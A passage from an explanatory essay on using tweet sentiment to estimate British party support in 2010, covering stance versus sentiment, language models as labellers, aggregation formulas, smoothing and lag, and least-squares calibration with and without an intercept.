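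Metaxas and colleagues concluded that hoping the errors will cancel "is not defensible". Gayo-Avello made the same objection in his review of the early studies, citing his own figures for Obama and McCain. I would put it less strongly, since unequal errors are harmless if they stay constant and the polls are good enough to correct for them. But few of the early studies checked whether their errors stayed constant.

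### Sentiment, stance and a stated vote

Even a program that never misread the tone of a tweet could get the politics wrong, because tone and political support are different things. Sentiment is how positive or negative the language is. Stance is whether the writer is for or against a particular person, party or proposal. A stated vote is a declaration of how the writer will vote or has voted. Some invented tweets show how they come apart:

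| Tweet | Sentiment | Stance on Labour | Stated vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't wait to see the back of Gordon Brown! | positive | against | none |
| Miserable choice. Labour again, I suppose | negative | weakly for | Labour |
| Labour's health policy is excellent | positive | for, at least on health | none |
| I love the Lib Dems but I'm voting Labour to keep the Tories out | positive | for, tactically | Labour |

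Similar cases turn up in real data. *Stance Detection* (2023), a guide for political scientists, gives the example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", a happy tweet from an opponent of Trump. Scoring only the sentiment towards the named politician does not always fix this. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) includes a tweet that is negative towards Hillary Clinton although its writer supports her.

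Mohammad and colleagues tested how well perfect sentiment scoring could predict whether a tweet was for or against a subject. They took the sentiment labels that people had given each tweet and converted them with the best simple rule, usually counting positive tweets as in favour and negative ones as against. They graded the results with an F-score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a method finds most of the tweets on each side and is usually right about the ones it picks. For Clinton, the only politician among the five subjects, the score was 62, compared with 37 for giving every tweet the most common label. It rose to 73 when they also used human labels for whether the opinion was about Clinton. For the legalisation of abortion, the score was 41, compared with 40 for the most common label.

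Sentiment is therefore a better indicator of support for a politician than for a policy, which is encouraging for estimating party support. But the result of 62 came from human sentiment labels, which are far more accurate than a word list.

Tweets that state the writer's vote are the closest match to what a voting-intention poll measures, but there are few of them. Only 9% of the users in Gayo-Avello's collection used #twitvote, and their votes differed greatly from the country's. Scoring sentiment lets researchers use far more tweets, but each one is weaker evidence of its writer's vote.

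### Language models as labellers

Researchers next tried classifiers that learn from hand-labelled examples instead of using a fixed list. Skoric, Liu and Jaidka reviewed 45 studies in *Social Media and Electoral Predictions* and found that such methods generally predicted elections better than word lists, but worse than surveys. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, don't need labelled examples. A researcher can give the model a whole tweet and ask whether its writer supports, opposes or is neutral towards Labour, then ask the same about the Conservatives.

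*Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 3,006 English texts, each paired with a subject. With its reasoning mode off, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gave the same label as the human annotators for 78.5% of them, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 for 74.8%. Both are far above the 41% and 47% for word lists in Massachusetts, though the texts and subjects were different. GPT-5.6 cost $3.90 for the whole test. At that rate, labelling the 300,000 tweets in the UK 2010 study would cost about $390, much less than buying them from X.

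Confusing support with opposition distorts an estimate twice as much as calling a supporter neutral. In a second test, on 2,584 Chinese conversations, GPT-5.6 gave about 655 wrong labels, but only 35 confused the two sides. The specialised model Jev, which nearly matched GPT-5.6 on the English texts for 7 cents, confused the two sides 373 times. Li and colleagues suggest that Jev had trouble working out who was replying to whom. This problem is common on Twitter too, where a reply such as "Exactly!" can't be classified without the tweet above it.

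Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the human labels. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) served as the three human coders and gave 13 models the same instructions they followed themselves on 14 political science tasks. All but the oldest model agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with each other. The humans agreed almost perfectly on which texts were negative campaigning, but no better than chance on which used emotive rhetoric. On one task, clearer instructions raised the humans' agreement score from 0.27 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A model could score how positive a tweet is, as a lexicon does, but which side the writer is on is probably easier to judge consistently.

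Scores on a scale can also bunch on a few numbers. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, asked several open models to rate texts from 1 to 9, for example on how negative a campaign advertisement was. Different models' answers bunched on different numbers. Averaging the numbers, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, improved the ratings.

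A capable language model mostly avoids the errors that a word list makes by reading words one at a time. It can tell the verb "will" from the noun, take account of "not", and give different labels to two parties in the same tweet. It can label a bare headline as neutral if the instructions include that option. It can also do some of the keyword query's filtering, such as discarding "Theresa may come on Sunday". *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports a test of this kind of filtering, in which the model GPT-6 Luna judged whether tweets were relevant to content moderation. It was right for 91.1% of tweets from 2021 and 84.2% of tweets from 2023. Two trained people also agreed less often on the later tweets, and the test used only tweets they agreed on.

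But a language model's errors can still differ by party. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) put the names of 1,319 politicians into the same 450 sentences and asked seven models for the sentiment towards the person named. The models rated left-wing politicians more positively and far-right ones more negatively, and the larger models had stronger and more consistent biases. Replacing the real names with invented ones partly reduced the bias. Trained classifiers can also be biased. *High risk of political bias in black box emotion inference models* traced one model's bias about politicians to the people who had labelled its training data.

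Errors can also change over time, for instance when a researcher switches to a newer model during a study. *A Bayesian latent class analysis approach* compares two programs' labels for the same 801 Canadian tweets about public health measures. A sentiment model found 58 tweets against the measures, and a language model found 195. The language model called far fewer tweets neutral, so it also found more support, 337 tweets rather than 244. If a researcher switched from the sentiment model to the language model partway through a series, opposition would seem to more than triple.

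A remedy is to label a random sample of tweets by hand for each party and each month, and measure the error rates from it. In the example above, the program scored 640 of 1,000 tweets as positive because it misread 20% of the favourable ones and 40% of the hostile ones. If $x$ is the number of favourable tweets, then $0.8x + 0.4(1{,}000 - x) = 640$, so $x = 600$, which is the true number. The same calculation works for a word list, but it needs a larger hand-labelled sample, because small mistakes in the estimated error rates distort the result more when a program is wrong more often.

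## From message scores to one figure per party per day

After scoring, each tweet has a positive total and a negative total. A poll has one percentage for each party, so the researcher must combine all the tweets about a party from the days of that poll into one sentiment score. Several formulas for this seem reasonable, but they can give opposite results on the same tweets.

### Removing unclear tweets

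Lampos may have lost many tweets by ignoring those that contained no word from SentiWordNet. If the lexicon covered 80% of the 300,000 tweets, the same share as for the Massachusetts tweets, roughly 60,000 dropped out. In *How Twitter Data Sampling Biases U.S. Voter Behavior Characterizations* (2020), which used a different lexicon, about 30% of tweets had no sentiment word.

He then tested an optional filter that removes unclear tweets, those whose two totals differ by less than a threshold, δ. He set δ to remove the 20,000 least clear tweets, about 6.67% of the collection. The three ways of weighting words produce totals on different scales, so δ was 0.025 for averaged weights, 0.0072 with the part-of-speech tagger and 0.0238 with synonyms. For example, a tweet with totals of 0.51 and 0.50 would be removed at a threshold of 0.025 but kept at 0.0072.

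### Means and counts

Lampos tried two formulas for turning the $m$ remaining tweets into one score. The mean score is the average positive total minus the average negative total:

$$S_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\text{pos}_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\text{neg}_i$$

The class count ignores the size of the totals. It takes the number of tweets that lean positive, subtracts the number that lean negative and divides by all the tweets kept:

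$$S_{\text{count}} = \frac{\#\{\text{pos}_i > \text{neg}_i\} - \#\{\text{neg}_i > \text{pos}_i\}}{m}$$

Here are five invented tweets about Labour, with invented totals:

| Tweet | Positive | Negative | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decent speech from Gordon Brown | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Labour leaflet came today, looks fine | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| Proud to be voting Labour | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.3 |
| Labour on the radio again, bit tired of it | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
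| Labour are liars and cheats, a disgrace, I'm sick of them | 0.1 | 1.6 | −1.5 |
| Average | 0.32 | 0.52 | −0.20 |

The mean score is −0.20, but the class count is (3 − 2)/5 = +0.20, because three tweets lean positive and two lean negative. One furious tweet causes the disagreement, and without it the mean score would be +0.125. Since a tweet's totals are sums over its words, a long tweet full of strong words affects the mean more than a short one, and adding synonyms can increase that effect. In the class count every tweet counts equally, so a tweet saying "looks fine" offsets one saying "liars and cheats".

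In the UK 2010 study, class counts gave smaller errors on average than mean scores. With the tagger alone, the mean absolute error was 23.0 points for mean scores and 8.9 for class counts. Lampos suggests that discarding the size of the totals may also discard noise. The advantage disappeared with synonyms, which gave the best results. When he estimated each poll from a model fitted to the other 67, the error was 4.36 for mean scores and 5.07 for class counts. In a separate test on 26 polls, the errors were almost equal, at 3.61 and 3.64.

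Both formulas count tweets rather than people, so frequent posters have more influence. *Validation of Twitter opinion trends with national polling aggregates* (2016), a study of the Clinton–Trump race, estimated the share of users on each side instead, because supporters of different candidates typically tweet at different rates.

### What the threshold changed

If δ is 0.15, a far harsher filter than Lampos's, the five-tweet example loses the leaflet tweet and the radio tweet. Their gaps of +0.1 and −0.1 cancel, so the remaining gaps still add up to −1.0, but the formula now divides by three instead of five. The mean score goes from −0.20 to −0.33 and the class count from +0.20 to +0.33, so both become two-thirds larger in magnitude. If the filter enlarged every day's score by the same proportion, calibration would produce a smaller weight and the estimates would not change.

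Unclear tweets have gaps too small to change the sum much, so with mean scores the filter can matter only if these tweets are more common on some days than others. The filter can matter more with class counts, because a tweet with a gap of 0.001 counts as much as one with a gap of 1.5.

The results fit this. With mean scores, removing the unclear tweets changed the average error by 0.06 points or less under all three ways of weighting words. With synonyms, the average error fell from 4.36 to 4.34, while the errors of individual polls had a standard deviation of 2.13. With class counts, the changes were larger and inconsistent. The error fell from 9.42 to 8.72 with averaged weights but rose from 8.93 to 9.08 with tagging. In the 26-poll test with synonyms, removing the unclear tweets slightly raised the error for mean scores (3.61 to 3.64) and slightly lowered it for class counts (3.64 to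 3.49).

Lampos calls the filter's contribution ambiguous. He says a researcher could learn the best threshold δ from data but would need a larger sample. With 68 polls, one of a dozen thresholds could fit the polls best by chance, as could one of many keyword lists.

### What the filter throws away

A tweet such as "I trust Clegg on Iraq but his tax plans are a mess" may score about equally positive and negative, and its writer may well be undecided. *Towards a Paradigmatic Shift in Pre-election Polling Adequately Including Still Undecided Voters* (2021) found that undecided voters in a survey before that year's German election differed systematically from decided ones. Leaving them out reduced the sample from 4,730 to 4,197 and relied on the false assumption that they would vote like everyone else. If undecided people write more of the unclear tweets, filtering those tweets out relies on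 the same assumption.

Most unclear tweets are probably not mixed, though. Bermingham and Smeaton (2011), in *On Using Twitter to Monitor Political Sentiment and Predict Election Results*, had nine people label tweets about Irish parties before the 2011 general election. Of 7,203 labels, 3,629 were neutral and only 153, about 2%, were mixed. They dropped the mixed ones because they were few and ambiguous. If British tweets were similar, Lampos's filter removed at least three times as many tweets as were truly mixed. The rest would be headlines, plain statements and tweets whose opinion the lexicon missed.

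Whether a neutral tweet lacks an opinion or expresses one depends on the subject, and researchers seldom say which they mean. *Clarifying Misconceptions in COVID-19 Vaccine Sentiment and Stance Analysis* (2025) reviewed studies of tweets and other posts about vaccination, where some argue that having no strong opinion is a sign of reluctance. Only four of the 31 sentiment studies with a neutral category defined that category.

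### Ratios

O’Connor and colleagues divided instead of subtracting. Their score for day $t$ is a ratio:

$$x_t = \frac{\text{positive messages on the topic on day } t}{\text{negative messages on the topic on day } t}$$

The ratio is unstable when there are few negative messages. With 30 positive and 3 negative messages it is 10, with 30 and 2 it is 15, and with 30 and 0 it is undefined. In the same three cases the class count, ignoring neutral tweets, rises only from 0.82 to 0.88 to 1. The daily ratio for "jobs" reached 10 at its highest, although its monthly average stayed below 5.

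A ratio is also lopsided. It is 2 when there are twice as many positive messages as negative, which is 1 above balance, but 0.5 when there are twice as many negative, which is only 0.5 below. Bermingham and Smeaton corrected both faults by adding 1 to each count and taking the logarithm, $\log_{10}\frac{\text{pos}+1}{\text{neg}+1}$. Equal positive and negative leads then give scores of nearly equal size and opposite sign, and a day without negative tweets still has a score.

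Having few positive tweets causes a similar problem. In *Sentiment Aggregate Functions for Political Opinion Polling using Microblog Streams*, Saleiro, Gomes and Soares (2016) classified tweets about five Portuguese party leaders during the country's bailout. Over 29 months, the prime minister, whose government was raising taxes and cutting salaries, received 69,723 negative mentions and 121 positive ones, or about four positive mentions a month. Four more positive mentions in one month would roughly double the ratio but hardly change the class count.

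Saleiro and colleagues put 25 such formulas into one model, fitted it to 16 months of polls at a time and let the algorithm select among them. The logarithmic ratio was the most useful on average, but the ranking changed from month to month and no formula was consistently best. The size of the error stayed about the same as the ranking changed.

The choice of formula can still determine whether a study finds a correlation. Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues (2021), in *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy*, repeated O'Connor's comparison of "jobs" tweets with the University of Michigan's consumer sentiment index for 2008 and 2009. With the ratio, they got a correlation of 0.65, almost exactly the original result. They then changed only the formula, keeping the same tweets, word list and dates. Positive tweets as a share of positive and negative ones gave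 a correlation of 0.48, and positive minus negative tweets, divided by all tweets, gave 0.00.

The last formula is close to Lampos's class count, except that he left out tweets with no listed word. Including them affects the result. Suppose there are 100 tweets each day, with 40 positive and 20 negative on Monday, and 20 positive and 10 negative on Tuesday, when more people post plain job advertisements. The ratio of positive to negative tweets is 2 on both days, but the net share falls from 0.20 to 0.10.

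Mavillonio, Borgioli and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Sentiment News with Transformer-Based Language Models*, used a language model to label every sentence in 143,755 financial articles and combined the labels with six formulas. The spread of scores for single articles depended heavily on the formula, with a standard deviation of 0.24 when neutral sentences stayed in the denominator, 0.68 when they were left out and 1.27 for a logarithmic ratio. Yet the six daily series correlated with each other at 0.90 on average. Two series with a correlation of 0.90 can still track a poll very differently. If one correlates with the poll at 0.65, the other's correlation with it can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.92.

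### Smoothing

Daily sentiment jumps around much more than most polls do. O'Connor's group therefore replaced each day's ratio with the average of that day and the $k-1$ days before it:

$$MA_t = \frac{1}{k}\left(x_{t-k+1} + x_{t-k+2} + \dots + x_t\right)$$

If the chance errors of different days are independent, a 30-day average has a chance error about five and a half times smaller than a single day's. The best correlation between the "jobs" series and Gallup's economic confidence index rose from 0.716 with a 7-day window to 0.763 with 15 days and 0.794 with 30. For the monthly Michigan index, 60 days often did better than 30. The group concluded that tweet sentiment is best for detecting long-term trends.

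Averaging over more days makes the figure slower to reflect a change in mood. If the mood about the Liberal Democrats had improved permanently on 16 April 2010, the day after the first televised debate, a 7-day average would have shown the whole improvement by 22 April. A 30-day average on polling day, 6 May, would still have included nine days from before the improvement and shown only 70% of it. This delay makes a nowcast much less useful, because the tweets in a 30-day average are about two weeks old on average, and during a campaign several new polls come out in that time.

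Smoothing also makes high correlations more likely to arise by chance. Two years of data contain only about 24 separate 30-day windows, and two slow curves that both fall and then rise will correlate strongly whatever they measure. Conrad and colleagues checked this by calculating how often tweets and survey moved in the same direction, a measure that ignores long trends. They did so 47% of the time from day to day and 52% from week to week, which is close to chance. From month to month, the figure was 70% if each month started on the 1st and 61% if it started on the 2nd.

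### Lag

O'Connor's group also compared the tweet average ending on day $t$ with the poll on day $t+L$, for different lags of $L$ days. Correlations were higher when the tweets came first, which suggested that sentiment on Twitter changed before the poll results did. For the Michigan index, the correlation was highest when the tweets led by 50 days.

A lead of a few days would be believable, since people can tweet about bad news on the day it breaks, but Conrad and colleagues could find no reason for a lead of months. When they tried every window up to 100 days and every lag up to 100 days in both directions, the correlation was highest near the longest window and longest lead. They concluded that the original relation was probably spurious, partly because the tweets that matched the index best were job advertisements (0.71) and irrelevant tweets, many of them about Steve Jobs (0.42). Tweets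 about economic news and politics had a correlation of only 0.17.

Ferg, Conrad and Gagnon-Bartsch (2021), in *A Critical Evaluation of Tracking Public Opinion with Social Media*, measured how high a correlation tuning alone can produce. They compared the sentiment of tweets containing "Trump" with his approval rating from January 2017 to August 2019, trying 45 windows and 61 lags, or 2,745 combinations. The best combination gave a correlation of 0.516. They then tried the same combinations for 497 unrelated words and symbols, such as "wanted", "enough" and "17". About 23 of these gave a stronger correlation than "Trump" did.

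"Trump" still beat 95% of the placebo words, so there may be a weak signal. But the best combination was a 45-day window with tweets lagging the approval polls by 30 days, the longest window and delay tested. Even if that relation is real, it is useless for a nowcast, because the polls were already available a month earlier.

Lampos used neither smoothing nor a lag, which left his scores noisier but current and gave him two fewer settings to tune.

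## Fitting sentiment to polls by least squares

For each poll, a party now has one sentiment score, such as 0.020, and one poll percentage, such as 40. Calibration finds the factor that converts scores into percentages. Lampos found a separate factor for each party by ordinary least squares.

### Finding the weight

Write $p_i$ for a party's percentage in poll $i$ and $s_i$ for its sentiment score on the days of that poll. The estimate is $w s_i$, where $w$ is the weight, and least squares chooses the $w$ that minimises the sum of squared errors

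$$E(w) = \sum_i (p_i - w s_i)^2.$$

The derivative with respect to $w$ is $-2\sum_i s_i(p_i - w s_i)$. Setting it to zero gives $\sum p_i s_i = w\sum s_i^2$, so

$$w = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

The second derivative, $2\sum s_i^2$, is positive, so this is a minimum, as Eisenhauer (2003) points out in *Regression through the Origin*. The estimate for a new day is $w$ times that day's sentiment score.

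Suppose three polls put a party on 40%, 38% and 42%, and its sentiment scores on those days are 0.020, 0.025 and 0.015. Multiplying each poll by its score and adding the results gives 0.80 + 0.95 + 0.63 = 2.38. The squared scores add up to 0.00125, so $w = 2.38/0.00125 = 1{,}904$. A score that is 0.01 higher raises the estimate by 19 points. The estimates for the three days are 38.1, 47.6 and 28.6, which miss the polls by 8.3 points on average, while guessing 40% every time would miss by 1.3.

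The estimates are bad because the polls fall when sentiment rises, and the formula cannot produce a falling line from these scores. An equivalent way to write it shows why:

$$w = \frac{\sum_i s_i^2\,(p_i/s_i)}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

This is a weighted average of the daily ratios of poll to sentiment, which are 2,000, 1,520 and 2,800 in the example. Poll percentages are never negative, so if a party's sentiment scores are all positive, the ratios are positive and so is $w$, even if the party's support falls when sentiment rises from one poll to the next.

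### Adding an intercept

O’Connor and colleagues fitted a line with two numbers, a slope $a$ and an intercept $b$, so that the estimate is $b + a s$. Their $s$ was the sum of the daily ratios over the smoothing window. Least squares gives

$$a = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})(p_i - \bar{p})}{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}, \qquad b = \bar{p} - a\bar{s},$$

where $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{p}$ are the averages. This slope depends only on how far each day's values are from the average. In the example the polls deviate from their average by 0, −2 and +2 points, and the scores by 0, +0.005 and −0.005. That gives $a = -0.02/0.00005 = -400$ and $b = 40 + 400 \times 0.020 = 48$, and the line $48 - 400s$ matches all three polls exactly:

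| Sentiment | Poll | Estimate without intercept | Estimate with intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 42 | 28.6 | 42 |
| 0.020 | 40 | 38.1 | 40 |
| 0.025 | 38 | 47.6 | 38 |

Without an intercept, the fitted relation is positive although the true one is negative. The same reversal happens with real data in hausetutorials' *What happens when you force the intercept to be 0* (2019). Regressing cars' fuel economy on engine size gives the expected negative slope, but removing the intercept makes the slope positive.

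R², the usual measure of fit, may not reveal the problem. It is 1 for a perfect fit, and for a line with an intercept it compares the squared errors with those from always guessing the average. For a line without an intercept, some programs compare them with the errors from always guessing zero, which are far larger and so raise R². Eisenhauer found that Excel used the average, while the linear regression procedure in the statistics package SPSS used zero. On the three polls above, R² is −33.6 using the average and 0.94 using zero.

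R² can be misleading when a regression has no intercept. UCLA's *What is regression through the origin* gives an example that predicts students' writing scores from their reading scores. Removing an intercept of about 24 raised R² from 0.36 to 0.97 and the slope from 0.55 to 0.99, although the intercept was clearly different from zero. Lampos avoided this problem by reporting average errors on polls that he had left out of the fitting.

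### Where the level of the estimate comes from

Suppose a party's sentiment score is the same number, $c$, on the days of every poll. Then $\sum p_i s_i = c\sum p_i$ and $\sum s_i^2 = nc^2$ for $n$ polls, so $w = \bar{p}/c$. On a new day with the same score, the estimate is $w \times c = \bar{p}$, the party's average in the past polls. Tweets unrelated to the election would give the same estimate if their score stayed constant. The tweets can therefore only move the estimate up or down from a level set by the polls.

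Real scores vary. If they vary by only a small fraction of their average, $w$ is close to $\bar{p}/\bar{s}$ and the estimate is approximately

$$\bar{p} \times \frac{s}{\bar{s}}.$$

Leaving out the intercept means assuming that support rises in proportion to sentiment. For a party that averages 40% in the polls, the fit gives an estimate of 44% on a day when its sentiment score is 10% above average, and 80% when the score is twice the average.

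Chance alone can change such an estimate a lot. The positive share of 1,500 tweets has a chance error of about 2.5 points, which moves the class count by about 0.05. For a party on 40% with an average class count of 0.20, that is a quarter of the average, so its estimate can move by 10 points even if nobody's opinion has changed. Estimates from a line with an intercept move less, because least squares gives a smaller slope when much of the variation in the scores is unrelated to the polls.

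Without an intercept, the estimates also depend on where the sentiment scale has its zero. Adding 0.1 to each score in the three-poll example gives 0.120, 0.125 and 0.115. The line with an intercept becomes $88 - 400s$ and still fits exactly. Without an intercept, $w$ falls to 332 and the estimates become 39.9, 41.6 and 38.2. The average miss drops from 8.3 points to 2.5, although the scores contain no new information. Adding a larger constant would bring all three estimates closer to 40, the average poll.

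This could partly explain why adding synonyms helped so much in the UK 2010 study. If the synonyms pushed the scores away from zero in the same direction every day, the estimates would have settled near the parties' average polls even if the synonyms carried no information about opinion. Refitting every version with an intercept would be a good check, because a constant shift in the scores would then not change the estimates.

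### Negative scores and scores near zero

People complain about governments, so a governing party's score may stay below zero for months. Suppose a party has had 30% in every poll and its score has always been −0.02, which gives $w = -1{,}500$. If the tweets get angrier and the score falls to −0.03, the estimate rises to 45%. If the score improves to −0.01, the estimate falls to 15%, and at +0.01 it is −15%.

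Lampos set negative estimates to zero. He normally rescaled the parties' figures to add up to 100%, but in these cases, which he describes as rare, he did so only if the remaining figures added up to more than 100%. An estimate that moves in the wrong direction is harder to spot than a negative one, because it can still be a possible result, such as 45%.

The fit fails differently for a party whose score is usually close to zero. Suppose a party has 40% in ten polls, and its score is 0.002 on nine of the days and 0.050 on the tenth, perhaps because there were few tweets that day. The formula weights each day's ratio of poll to score by the square of the score, so the tenth day largely determines $w$, which is about 1,073. The estimate is then 2% on the first nine days and 54% on the tenth, an average error of 35 points. A line with an intercept would give 40% every time.

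Something like this may have happened in the UK 2010 study. With the part-of-speech tagger alone and mean scores, Lampos's estimates missed the Conservatives' share by 36 points on average. The estimates must have been too low, because they put the parties in almost the worst possible order and the Conservatives led nearly all the polls. The Conservatives averaged about 40% in the polls, so their estimated share must have been roughly 5%. A more informative lexicon might have helped, but an intercept would have prevented an error of that kind.

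### The case for leaving out the intercept

Lampos tried intercepts and dropped them. He reports that they took large values, which left the model little freedom and caused overfitting, so it fitted the calibration polls much better than new ones.

A line with a large intercept can still fit the polls well. In the three-poll example the intercept is 48 and the line fits exactly. A very small slope is the problem, because the estimates then hardly move. Least squares chooses such a slope when sentiment explains little of the movement in the polls. For the 2008 American election, O'Connor and colleagues found a correlation of −0.08 between the sentiment of tweets about Obama and his support in the polls. The square of the correlation is the share of the polls' variation that a line with an intercept explains, which here is less than 1%. The best line is almost flat, and leaving out the intercept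 would hide that without making the tweets more informative.

Errors in the scores also flatten the line. Suppose the true relation is $20 + 1{,}000s$, with an average score of 0.02 and an average poll of 40%. If half of the variance in the measured scores is random error, the fitted slope will be about 500 and the intercept about 30. A large intercept can therefore result from noisy scores, even when opinion on Twitter follows the polls closely.

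Overfitting is unlikely to be a problem when only a slope and an intercept are fitted to 67 polls. With independent errors, the typical miss on a new poll is about $\sigma\sqrt{1 + k/n}$, where $\sigma$ is the typical error around the true line, $k$ the number of fitted values and $n$ the number of polls. If $\sigma$ is 4 points, adding the intercept raises the miss from 4.03 to 4.06 points. Neighbouring polls resemble each other, so 67 polls may contain only as much information as 10 independent ones, but the intercept would still add only 0.2 points. Overfitting is a much bigger danger when a model can choose from thousands of words.

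A better argument for Lampos's choice is that an intercept fitted to old polls ties the estimate to an old level of support. The Liberal Democrats' polling in 2010 shows the problem. In the target polls from January until the first televised debate on 15 April, they averaged about 18% and stayed between 16% and 22%. Three days after the debate, YouGov had them on 33%, ahead of the Conservatives on 32% and Labour on 26%, and attributed the surge to Nick Clegg's performance. Gilson and Dunleavy's *State of the race for 18 April* found that the median of the last five polls had risen 8 points in four days, so the jump did not come from one pollster.

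The polls moved little before the debate, so a line fitted to them would probably have had a slope close to zero and an intercept close to 18. Even a large increase in praise for Clegg would then have raised the estimate only slightly. A line without an intercept could have reached the new level, which averaged 29% for the rest of the campaign, if the sentiment score had risen to 1.6 times its earlier value. But before the debate, the same line would have turned every random rise in the score into a false surge.

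Refitting the line after every poll would keep the intercept up to date. O'Connor and colleagues did this for consumer confidence. In 2008 and early 2009 the slope was close to zero or negative, and the intercept followed the latest survey values. The estimates then looked much like predictions made from the survey's own past, as one would expect when the tweets contribute almost nothing.

### When a line through zero is reasonable

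A line without an intercept always passes through zero, which is sometimes justified. Eisenhauer gives the example of regressing sugar cane harvests on the area of farmland, since a farmer with no land has no crop. Even then, he advises caution if all the data lie far from zero, because the relation may be straight within the range of the data but curved outside it.

A sentiment score of zero for a party's tweets means that the positive and negative words balance, not that the party has no voters.

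Eisenhauer suggests two checks when it is unclear whether the line should have an intercept. One is to fit the line with an intercept and test whether the intercept differs from zero by more than chance would explain. The other is to compare the typical size of the errors with and without the intercept. For 96 birds' eggs, with height predicted from width, the intercept was −1.8 and clearly different from zero, and removing it raised the typical error from 2.12 to 2.25. He concludes that the intercept should stay, although no egg has a width of zero. For the calories in 13 foods, predicted from their fat, protein and carbohydrate, the intercept was indistinguishable from zero, and removing it lowered the typical error slightly, from 6.97 to 6.90. In theory, too, this line should have no intercept.

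Researchers could easily run both checks on sentiment scores and polls. The intercepts in the UK 2010 study were large, so the test would probably not have justified leaving them out. Lampos later included an intercept for each party in his models of British and Austrian voting intention, which learn from words and users instead of a lexicon (*Bilinear Text Regression and Applications*, 2014).

A compromise is to model changes instead of levels. Subtracting each poll from the next cancels the intercept, so a line through zero is correct, and Eisenhauer lists this among the legitimate uses of such a line. In the three-poll example, the polls change by −2 and +4 points and the scores by +0.005 and −0.010. Applying the formula for $w$ to these changes gives −0.05/0.000125 = −400, the correct slope. The new estimate is the last poll plus −400 times the change in sentiment since that poll.

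With this version, a surge enters the estimate as soon as one poll has recorded it. But each change between polls contains the sampling errors of both, which can easily hide small day-to-day movements in support. The method also needs a recent poll, so it's least useful where polls are scarce.

### A straight line and a fixed weight

Both kinds of line assume that an extra 0.01 of sentiment always adds the same number of points. Poll percentages must lie between 0 and 100, but a straight line can give values outside that range. If a party on 20% has an average class count of 0.10, the weight without an intercept is 200, and an average class count of 0.60 would give the party 120%. A smaller slope makes such results less likely but does not rule them out.

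A curve may be hard to tell from a line within the usual range of scores. OTexts' *Evaluating the regression model*, part of an online forecasting textbook, recommends plotting the errors against the predictor. If, for example, the errors are mostly positive at both ends and negative in the middle, the relation is probably curved. The Liberal Democrats' surge took them far above the range of the earlier polls, so no plot of the winter data could have shown whether the line continued straight up to 30%.

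The weight also has to stay the same over time. O'Connor and colleagues found that it did not for consumer confidence. Sentiment predicted confidence poorly until early 2009 and much better from the middle of that year. They suspected that Twitter had changed, because the number of messages grew 50-fold in two years and the early users were probably less representative of the public.

Over the five months of the UK 2010 study, the number of tweets about the parties grew as the election approached, so scores from January contain more random error than scores from late April. Random error in the scores flattens the fitted line, so a weight fitted to the winter data may be too small for the spring even if the relation between opinion and voting stays the same.

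Lampos knew that the number of tweets was changing. For his test on 26 polls, he fitted the weights to polls from two periods, 5 January to 24 March and 13 to 25 April. That is sensible for finding one weight for the whole campaign. But the second period includes the ten days after the first debate, so the test cannot show whether estimates from a weight fitted before the surge would have followed it.

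### Polls on neighbouring days

Least squares treats each poll as a separate piece of evidence. That is correct only if the errors are independent, meaning that a 3-point miss today doesn't help predict tomorrow's miss. With daily polls the errors are unlikely to be independent, because public opinion changes slowly and whatever the sentiment score fails to capture today will mostly still be there tomorrow. If the model puts Labour 3 points too low on Monday because Labour supporters rarely tweet, it will probably do so on Tuesday as well.

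Overlapping poll dates add to the problem. YouGov interviewed people on 13 and 14 April for one poll and on 14 and 15 April for the next. Tweets from 14 April count towards the sentiment scores for both, so an unusual day on Twitter distorts two scores in a row.

According to Penn State's *Time Series & Autocorrelation*, dependent errors do not bias the fitted weights but can make them look much more certain than they are. In its example, a regression of one company's sales on its industry's sales, the correlation between one quarter's error and the next was about 0.63. Correcting for it hardly changed the slope, from 0.176 to 0.174, but more than doubled its standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty, from 0.0014 to 0.0030.

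If the errors in 68 polls were correlated to the same degree, the polls would measure a party's average level about as precisely as 15 independent ones. This follows from the formula $n(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$, where $n$ is the number of polls and $\rho$ is the correlation between neighbouring errors. A researcher who treated the 68 polls as independent would underestimate the uncertainty by more than half.

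A researcher can check for dependence with the Durbin–Watson statistic, which compares each error with the one before. It is about 2 when neighbouring errors are unrelated and falls towards 0 when they resemble each other. In the sales example it was 0.73. When errors are dependent, Penn State recommends looking first for a missing predictor, and for party support the obvious candidate is the previous poll.

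If that does not help, the Cochrane–Orcutt procedure subtracts a fraction of the previous value from each poll and each score, and fits the line to the differences. The fraction is the estimated correlation between neighbouring errors. When the fraction is 1, the procedure models the changes from one poll to the next.

Dependence matters most when both series drift. OTexts regresses the number of air passengers in Australia on rice production in Guinea and gets an R² of 0.96, because both grew over the same decades. The strong correlation between errors from year to year is a warning sign. Such a regression can give reasonable forecasts for a short time but generally fails later. In spring 2010, the number of tweets, the tone of political discussion and the Liberal Democrats' support all changed within a few weeks, so a line fitted to those weeks could match the polls well even if sentiment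 had little to do with how people intended to vote.

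## Rescaling to the major parties

Least squares fits each party's weight separately, so the three estimates for one day can add up to 80% or 110%. Lampos therefore divides each estimate by the sum of the three. The rescaled Conservative figure, for example, is

$$100 \times \frac{\text{Con}}{\text{Con} + \text{Lab} + \text{Lib Dem}}.$$

### How one party's error spreads

In the three-poll example, the line without an intercept gave a party 47.6% on a day when the poll gave it 38%. Suppose that party is the Conservatives, and that the estimates for Labour and the Liberal Democrats are each one point too low. The three estimates add up to 107.6, so the rule divides each of them by 1.076:

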